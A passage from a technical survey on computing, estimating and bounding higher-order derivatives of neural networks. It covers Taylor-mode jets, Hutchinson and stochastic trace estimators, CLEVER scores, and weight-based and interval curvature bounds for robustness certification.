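| Plain Taylor mode | 0.60 ms | 5.5 MiB |
| Collapsed Taylor mode | 0.33 ms | 3.6 MiB |

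Taylor mode has a clearer advantage at higher orders. In a randomised version of the experiment with fourth derivatives, each additional direction took 44 ms with nested differentiation, 6.7 ms with plain Taylor mode and 5.1 ms with collapsed Taylor mode.

Collapsing only works for sums. It discards the individual terms, so it can't provide a full Hessian or show which direction has the most curvature.

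### Many mixed derivatives in one pass

Imoto propagates a chosen set of mixed derivatives through the network together, using precomputed tables of Bell polynomials, the terms in Faà di Bruno's formula. The set must include every lower-order derivative that its members depend on. For one seventh-order equation in four variables, 89 derivatives sufficed instead of all 330 up to seventh order. This cut the time per training step from 7.8 to 1.3 milliseconds without changing the final weights.

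Imoto also compared the growth in cost with that of nested differentiation. The test network had four inputs and two hidden layers of eight units. The times below, in milliseconds, are for a loss built from the derivatives at 20 points, including its gradient with respect to the weights. CoDiPack is a general differentiation library:

| Order | Derivatives in full set | Full set, nested PyTorch | Full set, Imoto | One direction, nested CoDiPack | One direction, Imoto |
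|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.051 | 0.17 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 15 | 6.6 | 0.12 | 1.8 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 70 | 101 | 0.80 | 141 | 0.053 |
| 7 | 330 | out of memory | 9.0 | 38,000 | 0.10 |

On such a small network, absolute times depend heavily on programming-language overhead, so growth rates are more informative. From order one to order four, Imoto's time for the full set of derivatives grew by a factor of 2.5 per order, nearly all of which is explained by the number of derivatives growing by a factor of 2.4. PyTorch's time grew by a factor of 3.9 per order. Along a single direction, the factors were 1.3 for Imoto's method and 8.5 for CoDiPack. JAX's Taylor mode took about four times as long as Imoto's code, but its time grew at almost the same rate, so the slow growth comes from propagating jets rather than from Imoto's particular implementation.

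### Working backwards from the output

HOPE propagates higher derivatives backward, from the output to the input. For each unit in a layer, it computes the first n derivatives of the output with respect to that unit alone and passes them to the previous layer. It computes mixed derivatives only at the input.

Xiao and colleagues report computing all derivatives through order six for a three-input network in 0.10 seconds. Nested differentiation took 60 seconds to compute the same derivatives and ran out of memory at order seven.

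However, HOPE's rules are incomplete for networks with two or more hidden layers. When two units feed into the same later unit, the output generally has a nonzero mixed derivative with respect to the pair, which contributes to the derivatives with respect to the input. The rules omit this mixed term. For h = tanh(f) at (0.5, 0), they give a second derivative along x2 of −0.678 instead of the true −0.944, and the omitted term accounts for the entire difference of 0.266.

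If the code follows the printed rules, the timings compare a partial calculation with a complete one. Xiao and colleagues also found that HOPE's Taylor polynomials fitted their test networks better than those from nested differentiation. They treat this as a sign of accuracy, but two exact methods should differ only by rounding error, so the disagreement needed an explanation.

Passing back the missing derivatives would correct the rules, but a layer of 200 units has 20,100 distinct second derivatives and about 1.35 million third derivatives. A jet needs far fewer derivatives because it follows a single path, along which each unit has one derivative of each order.

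### Costs compared

The table counts only multiplications by weights and leaves out the smaller amount of work done for each unit. C is the number of these multiplications in a forward pass, d is the number of inputs, and k is the order of the derivative. The example is the digit network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units. Working memory excludes the weights and the result.

The last row uses the factored form of the third derivative, with two vectors b_i and v_i for each hidden unit. One forward recursion gives all the b_i and one backward recursion gives the v_i, and each takes at most dC computation. The third derivative then takes about as much computation as the Hessian, provided that the later calculation can use the factors instead of the full array.

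| Quantity | Method | Time | Example, multiplications | Working memory | Numbers in result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One reverse sweep | 2C | 0.39 million | 1 per hidden unit | d |
| One contraction T[v, …, v] | One jet of order k | (k + 1)C | 0.79 million at k = 3 | k + 1 per unit, one layer at a time | 1 |
| Full Hessian | d Hessian-vector products | about 2dC | 310 million | about 3 per hidden unit | about d²/2 |
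| Full third-order tensor | Jets only | about ⅔ d³C | 64 trillion | 4 per unit, one layer at a time | about d³/6 |
| Full third-order tensor | Jets with a reverse sweep | about 2d²C | 240 billion | about 4 per hidden unit | about d³/6 |
| Third-order tensor in factored form | Two recursions | at most 2dC | at most 310 million | a few per hidden unit | 2d per hidden unit |

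## Estimating higher derivatives from samples

When a derivative tensor is too large to compute in full, a few well-chosen contractions can be enough to estimate the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, its trace or a sum of higher derivatives. As before, C is the number of multiplications by weights in a forward pass.

### Finite differences of gradients

A program that computes only gradients can approximate the product of the Hessian and a vector v. It computes the gradient before and after a small step rv, then divides the difference by r. This takes as much computation as the exact product, so it saves only programming effort.

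The third derivative contributes an error of about (r/2) T[v, v, ·], and rounding contributes an error that grows as 1/r. For the second derivative along x2 in the running example, the third-derivative error is about 0.42r. If each gradient has a rounding error of up to 10⁻⁷, the rounding error in the estimate is up to 2 × 10⁻⁷/r. The sum of the two is smallest, about 0.0006, near r = 0.0007.

A central difference subtracts the gradient at x − rv from the gradient at x + rv and divides by 2r. The third-derivative term cancels, leaving an error proportional to r². With r = 0.1 the result is −0.360, compared with −0.403 for the one-sided difference and a true value of −0.363. The best step is now about 0.005, with an error of about 0.00003, but each direction requires computing two new gradients.

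No step size is right for estimating the second derivative of a ReLU network. For f(x) = 1 − 5 ReLU(x − 0.1) at x = 0, a forward difference of gradients gives zero for any step below 0.1 and about −45 for a step of 0.11.

At order three, the same method applied to Hessian-vector products approximates T[p, q, ·].

### The largest Hessian eigenvalue

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value:

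1. Start from a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Hv. The current estimate is vᵀHv.
3. Divide Hv by its length to get the next v, and repeat from step 2.

Each round takes one Hessian-vector product and eventually multiplies the error of the estimate by about (λ₂/λ₁)², where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues in absolute value. In the running example they are −1.454 and 0.727, so the error eventually falls about fourfold per round. Starting from (0, 1), the first five estimates are −0.363, −1.018, −1.325, −1.420 and −1.445.

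*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) instead maximises the length of Hv by gradient ascent, with ten steps of size 0.1. Each step multiplies by H twice. On the example Hessian, ten steps from (0, 1) reach 1.400, so twenty products give a worse estimate than five rounds of power iteration. Gradient ascent with a fixed step of this size is slow when the curvature is small.

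Power iteration keeps only its latest vector. The Lanczos method uses all of them:

1. Multiply the current vector v_j by H.
2. Subtract the components along v_j and v_(j−1), then scale the remainder to length 1 to get v_(j+1).
3. Put the coefficients from step 2 into a small tridiagonal matrix. Its extreme eigenvalues estimate those of H.

Lanczos and power iteration need almost the same amount of computation per round. If the relative gap g between the leading eigenvalues is small, power iteration needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/g, while Lanczos needs a number proportional to 1/√g. In the running example, two rounds of Lanczos give both eigenvalues exactly. In exact arithmetic, Lanczos finishes after at most one round more than the rank of H, or 21 rounds if the first hidden layer has 20 units. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less orthogonal, so practical programs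 correct them as they run.

Apart from rounding, neither method can overestimate the largest absolute eigenvalue. Stopping early gives a value that is too low.

### The trace from random directions

Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace:

1. Draw a Rademacher vector v, whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Compute vᵀHv.
3. Average the results over N vectors.

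In vᵀHv, each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by v_i² = 1, and each off-diagonal entry by v_i v_j, which averages to zero. All the error therefore comes from the off-diagonal entries. *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) gives a formula for the variance of one sample, which is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries.

In the running example, the diagonal entries are −0.363 and the off-diagonal ones −1.090. If the two entries of v have the same sign, the estimate is −0.727 − 2.181 ≈ −2.907. If the signs differ, it is −0.727 + 2.181 ≈ 1.454. The average is the true trace of −0.727, but every sample is off by 2.181, and half have the wrong sign.

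The standard error falls as 1/√N, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 475 samples here, whereas two Hessian-vector products give the exact trace. For the digit network, reaching a standard error of 10% of the Hessian's Frobenius norm can take up to 200 samples. The exact Hessian also takes 200 Hessian-vector products, because the first hidden layer has 200 units. The estimator saves computation only if both the input and the first layer are much wider than the number of samples.

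*Suboptimal subspace construction for log-determinant approximation* (2023) gives a sample size for any symmetric matrix. A number of samples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² keeps the error below ε times the matrix's Frobenius norm with probability at least 1 − δ.

The samples also provide an error estimate. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) recommends using their sample variance to decide when to stop. This estimate can be misleading with very few samples. In the running example, two samples agree half the time, and the estimated error is then zero although the true error is 2.181. The collapsed Taylor mode of Dangel and colleagues reduces the computation needed for the average, but it discards the individual samples needed to estimate the error.

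Newer estimators first find the directions in which the matrix is largest, compute their share of the trace exactly, and sample only the remainder. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020) prove in *Hutch++* that this reduces the number of matrix-vector products needed for a relative error of ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. Their result applies to matrices without negative eigenvalues, but input Hessians usually have eigenvalues of both signs, which can cancel and leave a trace close to zero. In *Make the Most of What You Have*, Epperly (2025) further develops XTrace, which uses each random vector in both parts of the calculation. Epperly lists symmetric matrices with eigenvalues of both signs among the open problems for this family of methods.

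### Random jets at higher orders

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator*, extend random sampling to any weighted sum of the entries of a derivative tensor:

1. Choose a distribution of directions whose expected outer product equals the array of weights.
2. Draw directions from it and propagate a jet along each one.
3. Average the resulting derivatives.

A contraction is linear in the outer product of its directions, so the average has the correct expected value. Hutchinson's estimator is the second-order case with the identity matrix as weights. A jet of order k takes (k + 1)C multiplications. The standard error again falls as 1/√N.

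The directions can be dense, like Rademacher vectors, or sparse, each lying along one randomly chosen coordinate. For the trace, a sparse sample picks coordinate j and returns d × H_jj, so its error depends on how much the diagonal entries differ. In the running example they are equal, so a single sparse sample gives the exact trace. For a diagonal Hessian with unequal entries, a single Rademacher sample would be exact and a sparse one would not.

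The mixed derivative T_iij, for two different coordinates i and j, can be computed by moving the input along a curved path, by t²/2 along coordinate i and t³/6 along coordinate j. The seventh derivative of the output at t = 0 is then 105 T_iij, because 2 + 2 + 3 is the only way to write 7 as a sum of twos and threes.

Dense directions can estimate Σ_i T_iiii, the sum of fourth derivatives along the coordinates, although Shi and colleagues argue that they cannot. Their proof assumes that fourth moments reduce to products of second moments, which is true of Gaussian vectors but not in general. If p, q and r are independent Rademacher vectors and s is their entrywise product, then the expected value of p_i q_j r_k s_l is 1 when all four indices are equal and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of T[p, q, r, s] is Σ_i T_iiii. Sparse directions are still simpler, because each sample needs only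 one jet.

Shi and colleagues tested the method by training networks to solve an equation containing a Laplacian, with 100 sampled coordinates per training step. The table compares it with the exact forward Laplacian on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory:

| Inputs | Steps per second, exact | Steps per second, sampled | Error of solution, exact | Error of solution, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
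| 100 | 1,975 | 1,035 | 0.0043 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000 | 374 | 1,054 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 454 | 0.0056 | 0.0035 |
| 100,000 | out of memory | 157 | – | 0.0026 |
| 1,000,000 | out of memory | 14 | – | 0.0014 |

The errors are for the trained solution and are a poor measure of the derivative estimates' accuracy. With 100 inputs, sampling 100 coordinates without replacement covers all of them, so both methods compute the same Laplacian, yet their errors differ by a factor of more than two. Training also averages out sampling noise over thousands of steps, which an analysis of one input cannot do. Too few samples can still make the trained solution inaccurate. On another equation with a million inputs, 16 samples per step gave an error of 0.09, and 50 samples reduced it to 0.000005.

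### Searching for the largest third derivative

The spectral norm of the third derivative T is a maximum over unit directions, so averaging over random directions does not give it. Tensor power iteration searches for this maximum by repeatedly replacing a direction v with T[v, v, ·], scaled to length 1. Each round after the first takes about 4C multiplications, using a second-order jet and a reverse sweep.

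In the running example, the search can end at the true maximum of 1.60, along −(1, 1), or at the local maximum of 0.80, along (1, −1). Let q be the size of v's component along (1, −1) divided by the size of its component along (1, 1). Each round changes q to q²/2. If q starts below 2, it shrinks to zero and the search ends at 1.60. If q starts above 2, it grows and the search ends at 0.80. For example, the starting direction (1, −0.5) has q = 3, so the search ends at 0.80.

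About 30% of random starting directions fail in this way. Five independent starts would all fail only about 0.2% of the time, but with hundreds of inputs, the chance that a start leads to the highest maximum isn't known in advance. For general tensors, the basic iteration may not converge. Adding a large enough multiple of v at each round makes the value rise steadily, but more slowly, and the search can still end at a local maximum.

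### Why sampling cannot certify

So far the input has been fixed, but a certificate needs a curvature constant, which is an upper bound on the Hessian's norm over a region. As with gradient norms, the largest value among sampled inputs is only a lower bound on this constant, and using it as an upper bound can make the certified radius too large.

The gap between the two kinds of bound can be huge. Singla and Feizi computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue over test images of digits and compared it with an upper bound derived from the weights. These are the averages over pairs of classes, for sigmoid networks trained without a curvature penalty:

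| Layers | Largest value found | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 3 | 19 | 3,295 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 |

The true constant lies between the two columns. The comparison alone does not show how much of the gap comes from a loose upper bound and how much from inputs missing from the test set.

### Second-order CLEVER

In its original version, by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradient norms. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, apply the same idea to curvature:

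1. Draw batches of random points in a ball around the input.
2. Estimate the Hessian's spectral norm at each point by power iteration, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these batch maxima.
4. Take the fitted upper end as the curvature constant a.
5. Compute the score (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a, where γ is the margin and b the gradient norm at the input. If the score exceeds the radius of the ball, use that radius instead.

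The score is the distance at which γ − bε − aε²/2 reaches zero. It would be a valid certified radius if a were an upper bound.

For a network with tanh activations trained on CIFAR-10, the method used 100 batches of 200 points per image. The table gives average scores, along with the average size of the perturbations found by a strong attack:

| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | Images where second-order is higher | Attack |
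|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

Curvature information helped mainly for the runner-up class, which is usually the easiest to reach. A score below the attack distance is consistent with a valid certificate but does not prove one, because a better attack might find a smaller perturbation.

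The extrapolation assumes that the batch maxima follow the fitted distribution all the way to its upper end. Extreme value theory supports this only in the limit of large batches and under conditions on the tail that nobody has checked for a given network. In the original work, a goodness-of-fit test rarely rejected the distribution for gradient norms. But the test used the same maxima as the fit, which makes rejection less likely, and it cannot detect a narrow region that no sample reached. The second-order version has a further downward bias because power iteration can underestimate the norm at each point.

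The original scores have also failed in practice. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the first-order score exceeded the size of a successful adversarial perturbation on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On those images, the score overstated the distance to the nearest misclassified input. Weng and colleagues report that the differences were fairly small, but a guaranteed lower bound cannot exceed the true distance by any amount.

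Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs a case where the sampling fails completely. Rounding the inputs to 255 steps per unit hardly affects the predictions, but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz again. If a function of one input has ramps covering a fraction of 10⁻⁸ of the interval, there is about a 99.5% chance that 512,000 samples, the number used in the original experiments, all miss them. CLEVER would then estimate zero sensitivity. Smoothing the corners of the ramps gives an equally hard case for sampled curvature.

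*On Extensions of CLEVER* answers that an analyst who knows about the rounding step can treat it as the identity when computing gradients. With gradients computed this way, adding a step that reduced the images' colour depth did not raise the scores of a 121-layer network. This solves the problem for known transformations, but not for narrow regions of high curvature that arise during training.

Samples could give a guarantee if a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian were known. The curvature at any point would then be at most the curvature at the nearest sample plus this constant times the distance between them. But the samples would have to cover the whole region, and for a digit image with 784 pixels, even two values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ points (about 10²³⁶).

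## Bounding curvature from the weights

In the closed form of the Hessian, only the slopes σ' and bends σ'' of the hidden units vary with the input, and for smooth activation functions both have known limits. Replacing each of them with its largest possible size gives a bound that holds at every input, with no sampling. The third derivative σ''' plays the same role one order higher. Singla and Feizi and Wei and colleagues derive or list these limits for common activation functions:

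| Activation function | Largest size of σ' (s1) | Of σ'' (s2) | Of σ''' (s3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 0.770 | 2 |
| sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| softplus | 1 | 0.25 | 0.096 |

ReLU has no finite values in the last two columns, so these bounds do not cover it.

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the Hessian is the sum of w_j σ''(z_j) b_j b_jᵀ over the hidden units, and only the bends σ''(z_j) depend on the input. The matrix b_j b_jᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so raising a unit's coefficient can never lower the curvature in any direction. Singla and Feizi therefore set every coefficient to its highest possible value, which gives a matrix P, and then to its lowest, which gives a matrix N. At every input and for every direction v,

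vᵀNv ≤ vᵀHv ≤ vᵀPv

The largest eigenvalue of P and the smallest eigenvalue of N then limit all the Hessian's eigenvalues.

In the running example, f(x) = tanh(x1 + x2) − 0.5 tanh(x1 − x2), P has coefficients 0.770 for the direction (1, 1) and 0.385 for (1, −1). Both directions have squared length 2, so the largest eigenvalue of P is 1.540 and the smallest eigenvalue of N is −1.540. The Hessian of f has an eigenvalue of 1.540 where x1 + x2 = −0.658 and an eigenvalue of −1.540 where x1 + x2 = 0.658, so it attains both bounds.

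The method also accounts for the sign of each unit's curvature. Softplus is convex, so if it replaces tanh, the first unit can add only positive curvature and the second only negative. The eigenvalues then lie between −0.25 and 0.5.

The bounds are loose because the method chooses each hidden unit's second derivative separately. If there are more hidden units than inputs, there may be no single input that produces all the chosen values. In an extreme case, tanh(x) − tanh(x) is zero everywhere, but the method bounds its second derivative by ±1.540 because it lets the second derivatives of two identical units have opposite signs.

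### Deeper networks

For deeper networks, the Jacobians B_l and the influences F_l also vary with the input. Singla and Feizi bound each factor separately:

‖H‖ ≤ s2 Σ_(l=1)^(L−1) r_l² max_j S_(l,j)

Here r_l bounds the norm of B_l, with r_1 = ‖W_1‖ and r_l = s1 ‖W_l‖ r_(l−1). The row S_l bounds the absolute values of the influences, with S_(L−1) = |W_L| and S_l = s1 S_(l+1) |W_(l+1)|, where the bars take the absolute value of each entry.

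Several steps of the proof loosen the bound. Adding the norms of the layers' contributions ignores any cancellation between them. Within a layer, the bound multiplies the largest influence by r_l², even if the most influential unit does not lie along the direction that the weights stretch most. In the network 0.1 tanh(3x1) + tanh(x2), the first unit has input weight 3 and influence 0.1, while the second has input weight 1 and influence 1. The true curvature constant is 0.770, which the matrix bound gives exactly, but the deep bound gives 0.770 × 3² × 1 ≈ 6.93.

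The bound also assumes that every gain and bend reaches its maximum at the same input. In the chain tanh(tanh(x)), the lower unit's gain reaches its maximum of 1 only at x = 0, where neither unit bends. The bound is 1.540, while the second derivative never exceeds 1.036 in absolute value.

In wide networks, the absolute values in S can cost far more. Consider a tanh network with 1,024 units per layer and independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/1,024. The operator norm of each weight matrix is about 2, but that of |W| is about 25, because its entries can no longer cancel. The table compares the resulting bounds on a unit's influence:

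| Hidden layers between the unit and the output | Largest entry of S | Product of operator norms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 450 | 8 |

If every gain is 1, the largest influence in such a network stays near 0.1 at all these depths. The bound from absolute values is the better one near the output but much worse farther from it.

### Composing layers

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the curvature of a network one layer at a time, using operator norms throughout. Let h(x) = f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the Jacobian of h is Dh(x) = Df(g(x)) Dg(x). Between two inputs u and v it changes by

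Df(g(u)) [Dg(u) − Dg(v)] + [Df(g(u)) − Df(g(v))] Dg(v)

Write K for a Lipschitz constant and C for a curvature constant. The first product is at most K(f) C(g) times the distance between u and v. In the second, g(u) and g(v) are at most K(g) times as far apart as u and v, and Dg(v) contributes another factor of K(g). Therefore

C(f∘g) ≤ K(f) C(g) + C(f) K(g)²

This derivation uses no second derivatives, so it also covers ELU, whose slope is Lipschitz but whose second derivative is discontinuous. It applies to networks with several outputs, to residual connections and, with suitable changes of norm, to perturbations not measured in ℓ2. It also handles convolutions without special treatment. The earlier bound requires writing them out as full matrices, which Entesari and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

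Suppose four identical layers each have a curvature constant of 1. If each also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the rule adds 1 per layer and gives 4. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, the steps are

- after one layer, 1;
- after two, 2 × 1 + 2² = 6;
- after three, 2 × 6 + 4² = 28;
- after four, 2 × 28 + 8² = 120.

The Lipschitz bound on the output grows only to 16 over the same four layers.

Because K(g) is squared, amplification before a layer increases the curvature bound more than amplification after it. If four layers each have Lipschitz and curvature constants of 1, multiplying their output by 16 gives a curvature bound of 64. Multiplying their input by 16 instead gives a bound of 1,024, although the bound on the output's sensitivity is 16 in both cases.

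### Tightening the constants

The composition rule needs a curvature constant for each layer. For the layer σ(Wx), row i of the Jacobian is σ'(z_i) times row i of W. Entesari and colleagues put all the entries of this matrix into one long vector, the vectorised Jacobian, which has the form of an ordinary network layer with σ' as its activation function. Lipschitz methods for ordinary layers then apply to it and give

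C ≤ s2 ‖T W‖

where T is the diagonal matrix of the row lengths of W. This is never larger than the more direct bound, s2 times the longest row length times ‖W‖.

A second improvement concerns the Lipschitz constants. The product of layer norms only uses the fact that no slope exceeds 1 in size, so it allows for slopes of −1 that tanh never has. The loop transformation, LipLT, corrects this by writing tanh(z) = z/2 + ψ(z), where the slopes of ψ lie between −½ and ½. The linear halves of successive layers then multiply into a single matrix, and the norm of that matrix reflects how the layers fit together. For W_2 tanh(W_1 x), the result is

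K ≤ ½ ‖W_2 W_1‖ + ½ ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖

For example, the map from (x1, x2) to (0.5 tanh(2x1), 2 tanh(0.5x2)) has a norm product of 4, because one layer stretches x1 and the other stretches x2. The matrix W_2 W_1 is the identity, so LipLT gives a bound of 2.5. The true Lipschitz constant is 1. If this map is the inner part g of a network, LipLT reduces K(g)² in the curvature rule from 16 to 6.25.

LipLT can also tighten the bound within one residual layer. For x − tanh(x), adding the norms of the two paths gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, while the loop transformation gives |1 − ½| + ½ = 1, the exact Lipschitz constant. The number of matrix-product norms LipLT needs grows with the square of the network's depth.

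A third option is to fix one of the two inputs in the definition of the Lipschitz constant, because certifying a prediction at x only requires comparing x with other inputs. The anchored Lipschitz constant at x is the largest value of |f(y) − f(x)| divided by the distance between x and y, over all y ≠ x. For tanh, it is about 0.58 at 2, compared with a global constant of 1. For the slope of tanh, it is about 0.50 at 2, compared with a global constant of 0.770. The gain is small for units that are not saturated. At 0.5, for example, the anchored constant of the slope is still 0.76.

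The composition rule becomes

C(f∘g at x) ≤ K(f) C(g at x) + ‖Dg(x)‖ C(f at g(x)) K(g at x)

K(f) remains global because the other input can be anywhere. On digit classifiers of several depths, Entesari and colleagues found that anchoring substantially reduced both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds. But the calculation must be repeated for every input, and it doesn't bound the Hessian at other inputs.

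All of these methods rely on operator norms, which power iteration approaches from below. Singla and Feizi run 25 iterations, while the complexity analysis by Entesari and colleagues assumes only one. A rough estimate is good enough for a training penalty, but a guarantee requires an upper bound on the norm.

### The Hessian Lipschitz constant

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, extend the recursion by one order. Their method, HITAB, bounds how fast the Hessian of each unit can change. Let K and C be the constants of the previous layer as a whole, and let C_i and Q_i be the curvature and Hessian Lipschitz constants of its unit i. With W_j for row j of the weight matrix, unit j has the Hessian Lipschitz constant

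Q_j = s3 ‖W_j‖³ K³ + 2 s2 ‖W_j‖² K C + s2 ‖W_j‖ K Σ_i |W_ji| C_i + s1 Σ_i |W_ji| Q_i

Each term corresponds to something that can change as the input moves:

- The s3 term covers the change in the unit's own bend.
- The term with the factor 2 covers changes in the previous layer's Jacobian, which appears on both sides of the bend in the Hessian.
- The next term covers the change in the unit's gain, which rescales curvature from earlier layers.
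- The s1 term passes on changes in the earlier units' Hessians.

These are bounds on the σ''', σ'' and σ' terms of the third-derivative recursion. If we ignore the split into units, they combine into a composition rule:

Q(f∘g) ≤ Q(f) K(g)³ + 3 C(f) K(g) C(g) + K(f) Q(g)

The table applies both composition rules to the four identical layers, now with a Hessian Lipschitz constant of 1 each:

| Layers | Curvature, K = 1 per layer | Hessian Lipschitz, K = 1 | Curvature, K = 2 | Hessian Lipschitz, K = 2 |
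|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 28 | 168 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 120 | 1,520 |

HITAB's unit-by-unit version is looser in wide layers because it again adds up absolute weights. For example, a 16 × 16 orthogonal matrix with entries of ±¼ has an operator norm of 1, but each unit's sum Σ_i |W_ji| is 4. The last term can therefore grow fourfold per layer even though the layer doesn't amplify its input.

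Wei and colleagues avoid this growth by restricting the network so that no hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant above 1. They scale the input and the output by √γ each, which makes γ a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For n hidden layers with normalised or orthogonal weights, their bounds simplify to

curvature ≤ γ^(3/2) s2 n

third derivative ≤ γ² (3/2 s2² n(n − 1) + s3 n)

When γ, s2 and s3 all equal 1 and n = 4, these bounds are the 4 and 22 in the table. The Hessian bound grows linearly with depth, and the third-derivative bound grows quadratically. However, the restriction rules out some functions that an unconstrained network could represent.

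Their bound is a valid Hessian Lipschitz constant, although their theorem only bounds the derivative of the Hessian along one input coordinate at a time. Such a coordinate-wise bound is not enough in general. In the running example, the Hessian changes at a rate of at most 4 along either coordinate axis but at up to 5.657 along the diagonal. Their bound holds in every direction because the weight norms in it stay the same when the input axes are rotated.

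### The constants of the running example

Treating the output weights as a separate layer makes the constants of the running example too large. Entesari and Fazlyab merge the last two layers by writing the gradient of w·σ(Wx) as A σ'(Wx), where A = Wᵀ diag(w). In the example, A and W both have norm √2 and s2 = 0.770, so the curvature bound is 0.770 × √2 × √2 ≈ 1.540. The bound on the third derivative uses s3 = 2 instead of s2 and has an extra factor of √2, the norm of the longest row of W, which gives 2 × 2√2 ≈ 5.657.

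| Constant for | Layers separate | Last two layers merged | True value | Where the network reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.581 | 1.581 | 1.581 | x = (0, 0) |
| Gradient | 1.721 | 1.540 | 1.540 | x1 + x2 = ±0.658 |
| Hessian | 8.485 | 5.657 | 5.657 | x1 + x2 = 0 |

Even exact constants can give loose error bounds at a particular input. By Taylor's theorem, the error is at most 1.540/2 times the square of the step length for the linear prediction, and 5.657/6 times the cube of the step length for the quadratic prediction. For a step of 0.5 along x1 from (0.5, 0), these bounds are 0.192 and 0.118, while the actual errors are 0.047 and 0.0014.

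### How the gap grows with depth

In sigmoid networks trained without a curvature penalty, the gap between Singla and Feizi's upper bound on curvature and the largest curvature found on test images grew much wider with depth. They expect the bound to be loose for very deep networks because it uses the product of the layers' operator norms, which is already a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training alone left the curvature high, but penalising the bound during training made the gap much smaller.

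Part of this gap may come from high-curvature inputs missing from the test set. A chain of tanh units with weights of 1 has no such uncertainty, because its true constants are easy to calculate:

| Units in the chain | Curvature bound | True curvature constant | Hessian Lipschitz bound | True Hessian Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.04 | 5.8 | 4 |
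| 4 | 3.08 | 1.43 | 18.7 | 8 |

In long chains, the bound grows in proportion to the depth, while the true curvature constant grows only like the square root of the depth, because every unit that bends also reduces the signal reaching the others. These chains have no wide layers or mismatched directions, so the bound is loose only because it sets all gains and bends to their maximum at the same time.

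The bound is therefore only moderately loose if the layers do not amplify their inputs. Wei and colleagues compared randomly initialised tanh networks with two inputs, 16 units per hidden layer and two to five layers in total. The Singla–Feizi bound for unconstrained networks grew much faster with depth than Wei and colleagues' bound for networks with orthogonal layers.

Adding noise to the input gives a curvature bound that does not depend on the weights. Singla and Feizi consider the probability that a classifier predicts a given class after Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to the input. They prove that the Hessian of this probability with respect to the input has eigenvalues between −1/s² and 1/s². The best possible limit is about 0.48/s², found by choosing the set of inputs assigned to the class that maximizes the curvature. The result holds at any depth and even for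 ReLU networks, but it applies to the probability under noise rather than the network's own scores, and estimating that probability takes many noisy samples.

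## Bounding derivatives over a region of inputs

Curvature constants computed from the weights hold at every input, so they must account for each unit's maximum slope and curvature. Certifying a single prediction requires only bounds that hold near the input. Within a small region around it, each pre-activation varies only within a limited range, which restricts the unit's slope and curvature.

### Interval arithmetic

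The simplest method replaces every number with an interval. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, use it to enclose outputs, Jacobians and Hessians over a box of inputs:

1. Pass the box forward through the layers, computing an interval for every pre-activation.
2. Find the range of σ' and σ'' over each of these intervals.
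3. Run the backward recursion for the derivatives, using intervals in place of numbers.

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. For the Hessian, let M_l be the second derivative of the output with respect to the activations a_l. The recursion starts from zero at the last hidden layer and applies

M_(l−1) = W_lᵀ (D_l M_l D_l + diag(F_l ⊙ σ''(z_l))) W_l

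For one output of a network with n units per layer, computing an interval gradient requires on the order of n² multiplications per layer, while the Hessian recursion requires on the order of n³ because it multiplies full matrices.

In the running example, f(x) = tanh(x1 + x2) − 0.5 tanh(x1 − x2), let x1 range from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 from −0.1 to 0.1. Both pre-activations then lie between 0.3 and 0.7, both slopes between 0.635 and 0.915, and both bends between −0.770 and −0.533. Combining these ranges with the norms of the weights gives the following bounds:

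| Bound on the norm of | All inputs | This box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.581 | 1.447 |
| Hessian | 1.540 | 1.540 |
| Third derivative | 5.657 | 3.859 |

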